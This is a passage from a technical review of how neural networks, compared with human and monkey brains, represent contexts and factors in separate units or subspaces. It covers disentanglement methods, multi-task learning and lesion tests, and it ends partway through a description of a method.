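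This argument can't explain the networks with fully mixed inputs, which don't need to split the problem at all. Johnston and Fusi suggest that their hidden layers instead take on the structure of the required outputs. For C contexts, the effective dimension of those outputs is

n / (1 + (n − 1)/(CD))

With two contexts and three decision variables, this dimensionality is 1 for one task, 4 for ten tasks and 4.8 for twenty. Its maximum is 6, one for each variable in each context. The outputs approach this limit with fewer tasks when there are fewer decision variables, so subspace separation should also appear sooner. This is the opposite of the prediction for disentangled inputs, and the simulations confirmed it. Correctly predicting this reversal supports the explanation more strongly than a correct prediction in one direction would have.

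### The component that learns faster

Elimination explains why a network separates contexts, but not why it sometimes uses different units for each one. To explain this, Johnston and Fusi draw on the neural race. Each input with an intermediate level of mixing is the sum of a disentangled part and a mixed part, so they trained one network on each part alone and compared the two networks' average errors during training. As mixing increased, networks trained on the full input began to lose their context-specific units at about the level where the mixed part became faster to learn from.

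Removing all four irrelevant variables reduces the number of stimulus combinations from 256 to 16, which makes learning from the mixed part easier and hardly affects the disentangled part. This moved the crossover point, so that context-specific units disappeared at a lower level of mixing, as the explanation predicts. Changing the standard deviation of the starting weights from 0.001 to 0.8 also moved the crossover point but left the overall pattern much the same.

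### Factors within a context

Johnston and Fusi also looked at how each network arranged the decision variables within a single context. A network with one task mainly kept the direction that carried its answer. A network with ten tasks kept all three variables in a disentangled arrangement, as multi-task networks without contexts had done in earlier work.

Disentanglement was measured by training a linear decoder to read one decision variable from stimuli in which the other variables were fixed, then testing it on stimuli in which they had different values. The decoder's accuracy depended mainly on the number of tasks and little on the form of the input. The separation of contexts across individual units depended mainly on the form of the input and little on the number of tasks. A network trained on one task with disentangled inputs can therefore have context-specific units while representing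 little more than its answer, and a network trained on many tasks with mixed inputs can disentangle the variables within each context without any context-specific units.

Decoding was still more robust with disentangled inputs, which gave the decoder a larger margin (the distance between the two classes relative to the noise). The networks also kept more nonlinear combinations of variables than any task within a context required. With disentangled inputs, these combinations must have come from the random starting weights and the ReLU units.

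### New stimuli, tasks and contexts

Johnston and Fusi tested generalisation to unseen stimuli by holding one irrelevant variable at a single value during training and then switching it. Networks with disentangled inputs generalised well, but those with mixed inputs did much worse, however many tasks they had learned. In a mixed input, changing an irrelevant variable moves the decision variables into another subspace, where the trained weights are of little use. Johnston and Fusi think this may explain why laboratory animals sometimes fail after tiny changes to an experiment but generalise well in natural settings.

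Trained networks learned an additional task in the two familiar contexts faster if their inputs were closer to disentangled and if they had already learned more tasks. The networks were also trained on a third context, which in one version had a new context signal but the same rules as an old context. Networks with disentangled inputs learned this version faster, probably because they could reuse the subspace for the old context.

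In the other version, the third context had new random rules. According to the abstract, non-modular representations speed up the learning of such unrelated contexts, and the example networks did learn faster from fully mixed inputs than from disentangled ones. But the results were less consistent across all the inputs and numbers of tasks. Johnston and Fusi write that reducing the dimension of the input tended to make learning faster, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract. The evidence for the advantage in related contexts is stronger.

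### From lazy to rich solutions

Two years earlier, *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, by Timo Flesch, Keno Juechems and colleagues (2022), used a similar task to study the effect of starting weights. Each input combined a small image of a blurred blob with one of two context signals. The network had to report a value that depended on the blob's horizontal position in one context and its vertical position in the other. Flesch and colleagues trained networks with 100 ReLU hidden units, 30 at each of several starting weight scales between 0.01 and 3.

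As in the tree-planting example, networks with large starting weights (lazy networks) represented both positions in both contexts, while those with small starting weights (rich networks) compressed the irrelevant position. The rich networks also represented the two relevant positions along perpendicular directions. The lazy networks learned up to ten times as fast, but the rich ones tolerated input noise better. The rich networks were also easier to compress, performing at their best with three of the six principal components that explained 95% of the variance in their activity, while the lazy networks needed eight of nine.

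Under rich learning, up to about 60% of hidden units responded in only one context. Their weights from the two context signals had opposite signs, so one signal switched a unit on and the other kept it silent. While a unit was on, it responded mostly to the position that mattered in that context. About 35% of the active units responded in both contexts and did not distinguish between them. These units started with positive weights from both context signals, so the random initial weights seem to have determined which units became context-specific.

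Flesch and colleagues then silenced each kind of unit. Silencing the units that responded in both contexts did not impair performance. Silencing all the context-specific units reduced accuracy to about 70%, and the errors occurred on stimuli for which the two contexts require different answers. Silencing the units for one context impaired performance only in that context. In lazy networks, performance depended little on which kind of unit was silenced.

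Varying the starting scale was a convenient way to produce different solutions, but it was not necessary, because adding a penalty on squared weights also led networks with large starting weights to the rich solution. In a deeper network that learned from pictures of trees, the arrangement also depended on the layer, so any claim that such a network separates its contexts needs to specify which layer. Under rich learning, early layers kept both properties, middle layers represented the relevant ones along perpendicular directions, and the deepest layers placed both contexts' answers along parallel directions.

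### Human and monkey brains

Flesch and colleagues compared these solutions with brain scans of 31 people who had learned the tree-planting task. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 88% over training. For each brain region, the researchers measured how much activity patterns differed between every pair of tree-context combinations, then compared these differences with those expected from each kind of code. Early visual cortex mainly followed branch density in both contexts. Regions in the prefrontal, parietal and mid-cingulate cortex matched the rich networks: they compressed the irrelevant property and represented the relevant ones along perpendicular directions. People whose brain activity was closer to this pattern also kept the two rules more separate in their choices, although the correlations were modest (0.27 to 0.38).

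The scans can't show whether individual neurons are context-specific. Each measurement combines the activity of very many neurons, and separate groups of neurons would produce much the same pattern as shared neurons with separate subspaces. The comparison with networks is also inexact, because the people practised one context at a time while the networks were trained on both in random order.

Recordings from single neurons allow a more direct comparison, so Flesch and colleagues reanalysed existing data from the frontal eye fields of two monkeys that had judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Monkey A's neurons fitted the rich pattern best. About 65% of its responsive neurons were selective for colour in the colour task or motion in the motion task, and far more of these favoured colour. Monkey F's neurons responded only weakly to motion even when it was relevant, and a colour-only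 model fitted them best.

The evidence from neurons therefore comes from one animal, late in each trial. Earlier in the trial, monkey A's activity represented both properties, as in a lazy network. A recurrent version of the model reproduced this change because the context signal suppressed the irrelevant property gradually. The same circuit can thus produce a lazy-looking code early in a trial and a rich-looking one later.

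### What happens with a third context?

These results are compatible with *Make Haste Slowly* if the pattern it reports extends to tasks with two contexts. Jarvis and colleagues found no units specific to one context, but their tasks had three to five contexts, and each context-dependent group of units was active in all but one. With two contexts, the same pattern would make each group active in exactly one, so both accounts would predict context-specific units. This is an inference, since Jarvis and colleagues did not train a two-context version.

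The table shows where the accounts differ. The last column gives the overlap between two contexts' subspaces under the all-but-one rule, assuming equal-sized groups and excluding units that are always on.

| Contexts | Contexts per group if each has its own units | Contexts per group under the all-but-one rule | Overlap under the all-but-one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
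| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 3/4 |

Having only two contexts also limits the solutions a network can learn. If context alone determines whether a unit is on, the units that are on in both contexts act as a linear network, which can't solve the task, so at least some units must be on in only one. The proportions that Flesch and colleagues report are consistent with this, with two context-specific groups and one group that is always on. Unlike the common pathway in *Make Haste Slowly*, their always-on group was dispensable, probably because their task had no labels shared by all contexts.

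Opposing context weights also don't distinguish the accounts. The weights for two contexts can be perfectly anticorrelated, but with three contexts, the lowest correlation that all pairs can have at once is −1/2. Units with context weights of (2, −1, −1) and its rearrangements, each active in one context, reach this limit, as do units with weights of (1, 1, −2) and its rearrangements, each active in two contexts.

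The studies differ in more than the number of contexts. Jarvis and colleagues used one-hot items, whereas Johnston and Fusi's stimuli shared decision variables. One-hot items with a separate context signal don't fit on Johnston and Fusi's scale, because they mix an item's properties completely but leave the context unmixed. Jarvis and colleagues also gave each context its own output labels. Johnston and Fusi's networks had to apply conflicting rules through the same output units, which may make sharing less advantageous. For training, Jarvis and colleagues used plain gradient descent on the complete dataset, while Johnston and Fusi used Adam on small batches.

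Johnston and Fusi's 2024 experiments can't show whether networks develop the all-but-one pattern, in which activity serves every context except one, because all their networks first learned two contexts and were given a third only in later tests. When the third context shared the rules of an old one, the networks reused the old subspace, so some of their activity served two of the three contexts. But the shared rules are enough to explain this reuse, so it isn't evidence for the all-but-one pattern.

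A direct test would train the same networks on three or more contexts from the start and count how many contexts each unit serves. The published fraction of context-specific units would be misleading in that test because, under the all-but-one rule, it would fall to zero with three contexts, as it does in a network with no structure. The subspace measure could still distinguish the two networks.

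### Networks with many tasks, and one without a context signal

Studies with more than two tasks suggest that the similarity between tasks matters as well as their number. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) describes 20 networks that each learned five kinds of economic decision, with a signal for the current task. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces, while the fifth, which required remembering options that appeared one after another, used a nearly orthogonal one. After training, the signal was largely redundant for the four similar tasks. It therefore hardly served as a context for them, so their overlap doesn't show that networks share units between conflicting rules.

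Saha and colleagues trained networks on 11 tasks that included perceptual decisions, working memory and context-dependent choices. How modular the networks were depended strongly on the activation function. Networks with softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU whose output is always positive, were modular even at the level of single units. In networks with tanh units, whose output can also be negative, most units contributed about equally to both tasks being compared, and the separation appeared only in subspaces. This agrees with the efficient-coding argument that non-negative activity favours separate units. But comparing two tasks at a time can't distinguish units that serve one task from units that serve all but one, because both kinds can be active in one task of a pair and silent in the other.

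The context was an explicit signal in all these experiments except some of those with animals and people. Peck, Lu and Rissman (2026), in *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks*, removed that signal. People watched a stream of 1,600 object images in which some objects predicted the next one. The hidden context switched every 50 pairs, which changed most of these pairings. The participants learned pairings from both contexts without being told about them, and a coloured border that marked the context made no detectable difference to their accuracy in the final test.

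The researchers then trained recurrent networks with 150 hidden units on the same amount of experience, but without a context signal. Networks with a moderate spread of starting weights matched human performance best. They inferred the context from the recent sequence and represented it across many units. Besides lacking the context signal, these networks differ from the ReLU networks in using gated recurrent units, whose activity can be negative. Still, the results show that even two conflicting contexts don't always produce a dedicated set of units for each.

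## Training methods meant to separate factors

In the experiments so far, factors or contexts sometimes became separate as a by-product of learning something else. Other methods are designed to give each factor its own part of the code. The most ambitious use no labels, so the network has to learn from a collection of images alone that they vary in, say, size and brightness. Researchers call this unsupervised disentanglement, and the best-known theorem about it is an impossibility result.

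### Why images alone do not identify the factors

Suppose a program draws discs using two independent factors, size (z₁) and brightness (z₂). Both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), so it depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2,  v = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

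Since u² + v² = z₁² + z₂², the new variables are also independent and standard normal. A second program could pick u and v at random, convert them back to a size and a brightness, and draw the same pictures with the same frequencies. Its factors would be u and v, and changing either one would alter both the size and the brightness of the disc. Nobody could tell from the pictures, however many there were, which program drew them. An objective that depends only on the distribution of the pictures therefore provides no basis for choosing size and brightness over u and v.

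Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be mixed without changing their joint distribution. Infinitely many invertible transformations do this, and each makes every new variable depend on every old one.

The factors need not be Gaussian. If both are uniform between 0 and 1, a curved transformation can mix them by converting each to a normal variable, rotating the pair, and converting back. A plain rotation would be detectable because it would tilt the square of possible values. With a 45-degree rotation, the curved transformation moves the point (0.9, 0.5) to (0.82, 0.18) and (0.9, 0.9) to (0.97, 0.50). Changing one original factor changes both new variables, yet the points still fill the square evenly.

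The theorem does not rule out methods that favour some codes for reasons other than how well they fit the data, provided that the data suit the preference. Penalties on energy and weights, as in the theory of efficient codes, are one way to create such a preference.

### Thousands of models and the role of chance

Locatello and colleagues also compared six methods, all variational autoencoders like the β-VAE with different penalties. They trained each method on seven image datasets, at six penalty strengths and with 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. They scored the models on six measures of disentanglement.

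On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. With a favorable seed, a model with poor settings often scored higher than one with good settings. The starting weights may partly explain the seed's effect, since Jarvis and colleagues changed a β-VAE's disentanglement by altering only its initial gain.

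Chance matters more here than in most of machine learning because users can't identify and discard the bad runs without knowing the true factors. Every score in the comparison required those factors to compute, and quantities available without them, such as the reconstruction error, did not correlate consistently with the scores. Locatello and colleagues also chose settings using one dataset and score, then tested them on a different dataset and score. The chosen settings did at least as well as random ones in 54.9% of trials, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

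Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended the study to a total of more than 14,000 models and eight datasets in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They found systematic differences between the scores. Higher disentanglement did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples in either version of the study, although the models rarely disentangled well enough to make this a strong test.

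### Why some autoencoders align anyway

Random codes would rarely line up with the factors, so chance is unlikely to explain the successful runs. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced them to a shortcut in the method's implementation. The encoder turns each image into a mean and an amount of noise for every code variable, and it adds the noise to each variable independently. If the noise could be correlated across variables, rotating the code would leave the objective unchanged. Researchers call the independent version a diagonal posterior and use it because it is easy to compute, which is why the title calls its effect on the code an accident.

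Adding independent noise to each code variable can make the loss lower for some axes than for others. Suppose the ideal noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in size and 0.5 in brightness, because errors in size harm the reconstruction more. If each code variable carries one factor, the encoder can add these amounts. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, noise in either variable disturbs the size, and the best compromise is about 0.14 in both. The penalty contains −ln σ for each variable, where σ is the standard deviation of its noise, and this term rises as the noise shrinks. The rotated code's loss is therefore about 0.96 higher per image. If errors in size and brightness did equal harm, rotation would not change the loss.

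Two later experiments removed the shortcut by allowing more flexible noise. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, trained autoencoders on dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes that vary in five factors. Disentanglement broadly rose with the penalty strength β when the noise was independent, but showed no clear trend when the noise could be correlated. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, changed only the noise in a β-VAE, making it more flexible. A standard disentanglement score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes. The ordinary β-VAE's scores varied widely across the ten runs, but the drop appeared on all five measures and both datasets.

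Allen also suggests why the effect is unreliable. He derived an exact equation linking the noise to the decoder's derivatives, but it constrains them only on average over the noisy codes for each image, so an individual point in the code can break the pattern. The equation may also explain why a larger β helps, since it spreads the noise, and therefore the constraint, over a wider region.

Independent noise favors codes that align with the axes, which is not quite the same as favoring one variable per factor. In a test from *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026), the model arranged 96 orientations in a ring. With independent noise, the ring became a rounded square with sides parallel to the axes, but orientation still occupied two code variables. In the square, 75% of segments lay within 22.5 degrees of an axis, compared with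 50% for a circle.

Whether these methods separate the factors also depends on the data. In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) argue that the code variables follow the directions in which similar images differ most, and that in the standard datasets these happen to match the factors. They slightly altered every image in dSprites and 3DShapes, without changing the factors, so that other directions became more prominent. The leading autoencoder methods then failed to separate the factors, while a method that used the order of images in time was unaffected. High scores on the original datasets are therefore weak evidence that these methods would find the factors in other images.

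### Making the assumptions explicit

Simon and colleagues turned the accidental preference into a definition. They count variables as factors only if each one changes the observation in a direction perpendicular to the others. If f is the function that produces an observation from the factors z, this means

(∂f/∂zᵢ) · (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for every pair i ≠ j

Requiring the factors to be perpendicular is not enough to identify them. The position of a ball on a rectangular field can be described by x and y or by its distance and angle from the centre, and both pairs of coordinates are perpendicular. Simon and colleagues therefore also require that every combination of factor values be possible, a range condition like the one that matters for efficient codes. The x and y coordinates meet this condition, but the polar coordinates do not, because the largest distances occur only towards the corners.

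With these two conditions and a technical restriction on how factors interact, they prove that the data determine the factors, even correlated ones, up to their order and the scale on which each is measured. This result doesn't contradict the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which applies when nothing restricts how the factors produce the data. A related result by Simon and colleagues covers independent factors, at most one of which may be Gaussian, so it does not apply to the rotated discs.

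The researchers tested the idea with normalising flows, which are invertible networks that convert data into code variables. Across 720 trained models with three, six or nine factors, ordinary flows fitted the data but did not recover the factors. Flows with a penalty for non-perpendicular effects often recovered them almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were independent. However, the researchers generated the data to satisfy their own conditions, so the results do not show whether the things people regard as factors in photographs have perpendicular effects.

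### What many tasks add

Labels can replace some of these assumptions about the data, even when the labels don't specify the factors. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (2023), Johnston and Fusi trained feedforward networks on many classifications of the same inputs. The networks developed abstract codes, which are disentangled in the loose, geometric sense.

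Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2025), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, worked out when this must happen. In their set-up, each stimulus has D continuous factors, and the network receives a series of noisy measurements of them, scrambled by a fixed nonlinear function. The network answers N yes-or-no questions about each stimulus at once. Question i is whether cᵢ · x exceeds bᵢ, where x is the list of factors, cᵢ is a direction and bᵢ is a threshold. Each question therefore divides the space of factors with a flat boundary.

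Their theorem assumes that there are at least as many questions as factors (N ≥ D), that the directions cᵢ span the whole space, and that the measurements contain noise. It then has three parts:

1. Any network that gives the correct probability for every answer must encode the best estimate of all D factors in its hidden state.
2. If the output function is a sigmoid or something similar, a linear readout can recover this estimate to a close approximation.
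3. If the boundaries are random and N is much larger than D, the directions for different factors are orthogonal.

The proof works backwards from the answers. After t measurements with noise of standard deviation σ, the correct probability for question i is

pᵢ = Φ((√t/σ)(cᵢ · μ − bᵢ))

where μ is the average of the unscrambled measurements, cᵢ has length 1 and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability therefore reveals how far μ lies from the boundary. Take two factors, thresholds of zero and σ/√t = 0.1, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the network's answers are 0.84 and 0.98, the distances are about 0.1 and 0.2. The first gives μ₁ = 0.1, and solving 0.6μ₁ + 0.8μ₂ = 0.2 gives μ₂ = 0.175. Two distances fix a point in two dimensions, and D suitable distances fix a point in D dimensions.

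This also explains why the theorem requires noise. Without noise, both correct answers would be exactly 1, showing only that the stimulus lies on the "yes" side of each boundary. A noisy stimulus is harder to classify near a boundary than far from it, so a network that outputs accurate probabilities must represent the distance to each boundary.

Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 64 ReLU units on stimuli with two factors. A linear decoder trained on three quadrants of the factor space explained 96% of the variance in the fourth, compared with 97% for a decoder trained on all four. With more factors, decoding was poor when there were fewer tasks than factors and improved once the numbers were equal. Transformers represented the factors in nearly orthogonal directions when there were about as many tasks as factors, while recurrent networks needed many more tasks. Extra noise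 during training improved generalisation enough that three tasks with more noise did as well as twelve with less.

Units in both kinds of network still had mixed selectivity for the two factors. The theorem allows this because it concerns what a linear readout can recover, and a linear readout can recover factors that a rotation has mixed across units. Only about 10% of units in the recurrent networks were active at a time, but this sparse activity did not give each factor its own units. Vafidis and colleagues point out that scores that measure whether each unit encodes a single factor could miss the disentanglement in such networks.

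They also stress that the tasks must constrain the code simultaneously, which they think is why networks that perform one task at a time, according to context, typically do not learn disentangled representations. Johnston and Fusi's contextual networks fit this account. Within a context, these networks disentangled the decision variables when they had to answer many questions about each stimulus, but not when they had to answer only one.

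Only some set-ups require one task per factor. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) shows, for another class of models, that training on labels with far fewer dimensions than there are factors can still largely disentangle the factors.

### Winner-take-all groups

Changing the hidden layer can make a network represent factors in separate units instead of just along separate directions. In a winner-take-all group, the unit with the largest input outputs 1 and the others output 0. In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning*, Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein (2026) put several such groups, called heads, just before the readout of a multi-task network. Their factors are categories, such as red, green and blue, and each category has an indicator that is 1 when it applies and 0 otherwise. In each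 task, the network must estimate a probability that depends on a weighted sum of these indicators.

An argument like that of Vafidis and colleagues shows that every indicator is a weighted sum of the heads' outputs if the tasks are varied enough and the network answers them all perfectly. Gutheil and colleagues prove that when the heads match the factors in number and size, each head must represent one factor and each of its units one category, though the order is arbitrary.

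Two factors with three categories each, colour and shape, are enough to see why. The network has two heads of three units.

1. A weighted sum of the outputs is one number set by the winner in head 1 plus another set by the winner in head 2. The indicator for red must always be 0 or 1. If both numbers could vary, their sum would take at least three values (low plus low, high plus low, and high plus high), so red depends on only one head.
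2. Red and blue must depend on the same head. Otherwise some pair of winners would switch both on, and an object can't be both.
3. Colour and shape can't depend on the same head, because its three possible winners would have to distinguish nine combinations.
4. Each head therefore has three winners for three categories, and they must match one to one.

The argument requires every pair of winners to occur. Every pair does occur if all nine combinations of colour and shape occur, since each combination needs its own pair and there are only nine pairs. The code can no longer be rotated, because rotating a one-hot block produces a block that isn't one-hot.

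The main test used five factors with five categories each, which a random network scrambled into 70 numbers. Gutheil and colleagues trained five networks with matching heads on 30 tasks. Three solved the tasks perfectly, and those three had the one-to-one code that the theorem predicts. The other two do not contradict the theorem, which describes only perfect solutions, but they show that gradient descent may not find one. The abrupt choice of a winner makes training hard. Gutheil and colleagues tried a smooth version, but it tended to produce no clear winner, so they kept the abrupt choice and added random noise to help the search.

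Networks could still separate the factors when heads had more units than the factors had categories. With ten units in every head and three to nine categories per factor, four of five networks solved 50 tasks perfectly. In these networks, each head still represented one factor, though several units could represent the same category. The fifth network used the spare units to spread information about one factor over two heads. Training could also succeed with somewhat fewer tasks than the theorem requires. When the number of units matched the number of categories, with 25 categories in total, three of five runs succeeded with 20 tasks, but none did with fewer.

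With an added penalty that kept the readout weights sparse, three of five networks perfectly separated the four factors in a coloured version of dSprites. The separation was weaker without the penalty.

The codes also helped with new tasks. In the version with larger heads, a classifier trained on the heads' outputs for 100 examples scored 0.993 on unseen combinations, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on the scrambled input scored 0.973 with 4,400 examples. This comparison shows that the trained encoder as a whole helped, but not how much the separate units contributed, because the researchers did not test an ordinary hidden layer trained on the same tasks.

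### A penalty based on noisy neurons

Winner-take-all heads build groups into the network, whereas Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, started from an ordinary, fully connected network and penalised mixing. Their idea comes from real neurons, whose firing varies more as it gets stronger. If spikes follow a Poisson process, the variance is proportional to the firing rate.

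Consider a unit with activity h and noise of variance σ²|h|^α. A connection with weight w passes this noise on and adds σ²w²|h|^α to the variance of the next unit's input. Adding this up over all connections and dropping the constant gives a penalty that needs no actual noise:

L = Σ w²|h|^α

With α = 0, the noise doesn't depend on activity and the penalty is ordinary weight decay. Poisson noise has α = 1, and noise proportional to activity has α = 2. Despite the title, the main experiments with the penalty used α = 2, although α = 1 also worked.

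The basic task had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different nonlinear function of one input. The network had three hidden layers of 32 units. To find modules, Qian and colleagues grouped units in each layer by the similarity of their incoming weights. The weighted-activity penalty produced four groups, one for each input. A unit can respond only to inputs that reach it, so each factor also had its own units.

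Weight decay produced no such groups, which agrees with the analysis of linear codes, where separate units can't be distinguished from rotated ones by their weights alone. Penalising activity alone did produce them but left some units permanently silent. The weighted version avoids this because a unit with small outgoing weights incurs almost no penalty and can become active again. Networks with tanh or sigmoid units became less modular than those with ReLU-like units. Dropout, which randomly silences units during training, also led to modules, and its noise has the same form as the α = 2 case.

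In the basic task, the inputs were already the factors. Qian and colleagues made a harder version by rotating two of the four inputs by 45 degrees before applying the functions, so the network first had to find the right combinations. The first hidden layer then had three groups, one of which combined the two rotated inputs, and the later layers had four. When the task instead mixed two of the outputs at the end, the network kept four groups until its last layer. In both cases, it mixed variables only where the task required it. However, the outputs in the harder version helped the network find the factors, because each output was a function of just one factor.

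The number of examples needed to find modules also grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Qian and colleagues attribute this to the need to check, in each small region of the input space, which inputs affect which outputs. If each region's width is 1/m of the full range, the number of examples needed grows roughly as D·mᴰ for D inputs. With m = 5, going from four inputs to five would take about six times as many examples.

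With enough data, networks trained with the penalty tolerated noise better than networks trained with weight decay, although neither was trained with noise. A network that mixes its inputs can give the right answer by making the irrelevant contributions cancel, and noise disrupts this cancellation. Modules appeared and robustness improved at about the same amount of data.

The evidence on composition comes from different networks, in which Qian and colleagues hard-wired separate modules for two inputs. They trained these networks with ordinary weight decay on a bell-shaped function of both inputs, using data only from the two quadrants where the inputs had the same sign. Most of the modular networks were also accurate in the other two quadrants, while fully connected networks were not. In about two or three of 20 runs, the modular network learned a different function that fitted the training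 data equally well. The experiment shows that hard-wired modules can help a network generalize to new combinations of input signs, but it does not show that modules produced by the penalty would do the same.

### What each method has to be given

Every method that worked had some help identifying the factors. None of the experiments included a context signal that changed the correct response to a stimulus, so their results concern only factors.

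| Method | What it needs | Separate directions for factors | Separate units for factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with independent noise | No labels, but factors that match the main variation in the images and have unequal effects | Sometimes | Sometimes, depending on the seed |
| Flow with perpendicular effects (Simon and colleagues) | No labels, but factors with perpendicular effects and all combinations possible | Yes | Yes, one code variable each |
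| Many simultaneous tasks (Vafidis and colleagues) | Labels for at least as many varied tasks as factors, and noise | Yes, and orthogonal with enough tasks | No |
| Winner-take-all heads (Gutheil and colleagues) | Probabilities for many varied tasks, categorical factors and suitable heads | Yes, if training succeeds | Yes, if training succeeds |
| Weighted-activity penalty (Qian and colleagues) | Outputs that depend on separate factors, a penalty and dense data | Yes | Yes |

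The methods that yield separate units all give the individual axes of the code a special role. They do this through independent noise, perpendicular effects, competition between units, a penalty on each unit's activity, or quantised latents, which restrict each code variable to a few values. Training on diverse tasks does not give the axes such a role, however many tasks are added.

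## Damage tests: can functions be separated when units are shared?

Most of the evidence so far shows what units respond to or what a readout could recover from them, but not which units a network needs for a given function. To find out, researchers damage the network and measure what it can no longer do. Neuroscientists call this damage a lesion, and machine learning researchers call it an ablation. The simplest kind sets the activity of chosen units to zero.

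### Why responses are not enough

A unit can track a variable perfectly and still contribute nothing to the network's output, for instance because its outgoing weights are zero or later units cancel its effect. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) uses toy examples and artificial networks to show that a unit's activity need not indicate its causal contribution.

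Saha and colleagues trained ten recurrent networks on noisy motion and colour signals, with a context signal that determined which one to report. They used regression to find the direction in the networks' activity that best predicted each signal, and each direction explained about three-quarters of its signal's variance. But deleting either direction at every time step changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

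Damaging one part of a network is not enough to show that functions are separate either. Suppose silencing 20 units lowers accuracy on task A from 90% to 60% and leaves task B at 95%. The units may be specific to A, or A may be harder, so that any damage shows up there first. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes silencing each functional group of units in turn but measuring the effect on only one of the five tasks. This can rank the groups by their importance for that task but can't show that any of them is specific to it. Difficulty alone can't explain a double dissociation, in which damaging a second group of units also harms B and spares A.

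Double dissociations can mislead too. If two units do the same job, silencing either one alone may have no effect, although silencing both would. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, lesioned every node and link of a small network that played an arcade game. They compared single lesions with simultaneous ones because functions often arise from groups of interacting elements. A double dissociation also tests only two functions, so it can miss a third that depends on both parts, as in the three-context network of Jarvis and colleagues.

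### Clusters of units in networks with many tasks

In 2019, neuroscientists trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 tasks modelled on animal experiments, with an input that indicated the current task. For each unit and task, they measured how much the unit's activity varied across stimuli. In one example network, the units formed about 15 clusters, each active in a subset of the tasks. The clusters matched processes shared across tasks better than they matched individual tasks. One cluster was active in the tasks that require a response in the opposite direction to the stimulus, and another in tasks that require comparing two stimuli, shown either together or one after the other.

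Two of the 20 tasks are contexts in the strict sense. Both present stimuli in two modalities, but the network must compare strengths in the first modality in one task and in the second modality in the other. One group of units was active mainly in the first context, another mainly in the second, and a third equally in both. Silencing the first group abolished performance in the first context only, and silencing the second group did the reverse. Silencing the third group impaired performance on all the decision tasks. The network therefore used separate units to select the input in each context and shared units to make the decision. In the feedforward networks of Flesch and colleagues, by contrast, the units active in both contexts were not needed.

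Such clusters did not always form. The same team trained 256 networks with different settings and found that the activation function mattered most. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU units had over five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh or rectified tanh units (tanh with negative values set to zero) had only two, the fewest the method could return.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, investigated what the clusters do. They trained networks on a simplified set of 15 tasks and looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that would stay the same if the input stayed constant. A dynamical motif is an arrangement of fixed points, and the movement of activity around them, that carries out one step of a computation. For example, the networks used a ring of fixed points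 to remember a direction. When the stimulus disappeared, the activity settled at the place on the ring that corresponded to the stimulus's direction.

Several tasks that required this kind of memory used the same ring. To test for sharing, Driscoll and colleagues changed the task signal from one task's value to another's in small steps and followed the relevant fixed point. They counted the motif as shared if the point moved smoothly and kept its stability, and counted two motifs if it jumped, though they acknowledge that a different path between the signals might have revealed a smooth connection. Networks almost ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared motifs, so a lack of units doesn't explain the reuse.

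When activity could not be negative, clusters of units implemented the motifs. Silencing the cluster for delayed responses impaired performance only on tasks that included a delayed response. In those tasks, the lesion barely moved the fixed points while the stimulus was on but displaced them when the network had to respond. But the boundaries between clusters were partly arbitrary, and for two of the six lesions the researchers silenced two neighbouring clusters together.

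Tanh networks grouped the tasks similarly but had no matching clusters of units. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that the clusters exist in these networks but do not line up with the unit axes. Their explanation, which resembles the argument from efficient coding, is that motifs that might interfere with each other need orthogonal subspaces, and these subspaces tend to use different units when activity is non-negative and training penalises it.

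Rectified tanh is a problem for this explanation because its output is never negative but does level off. The 2019 team found few clusters with it and linked clustering to activity that does not level off. Driscoll and colleagues found that non-negative functions, including rectified tanh, produced specialised units. The two teams used different measures and penalties, so it isn't clear which property matters. The evidence for hidden clusters in tanh networks also came from similarities in activity, with no test of damage to the proposed subspaces.

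### Damage after a change of coordinates

Saha and colleagues carried out that test on their 11-task networks, which had 256 softplus or tanh units, and concentrated on two of the tasks. In Anti, the network sees one stimulus and must respond in the opposite direction. In DM1, it sees two stimuli and must report the direction of the stronger one. The test has four steps:

1. Record the hidden activity h during both tasks.
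2. Train a matrix Q together with two linear readouts, so that one block of Qh is sufficient for the correct answers in Anti and another block is sufficient for DM1. The remaining dimensions form a residual block.
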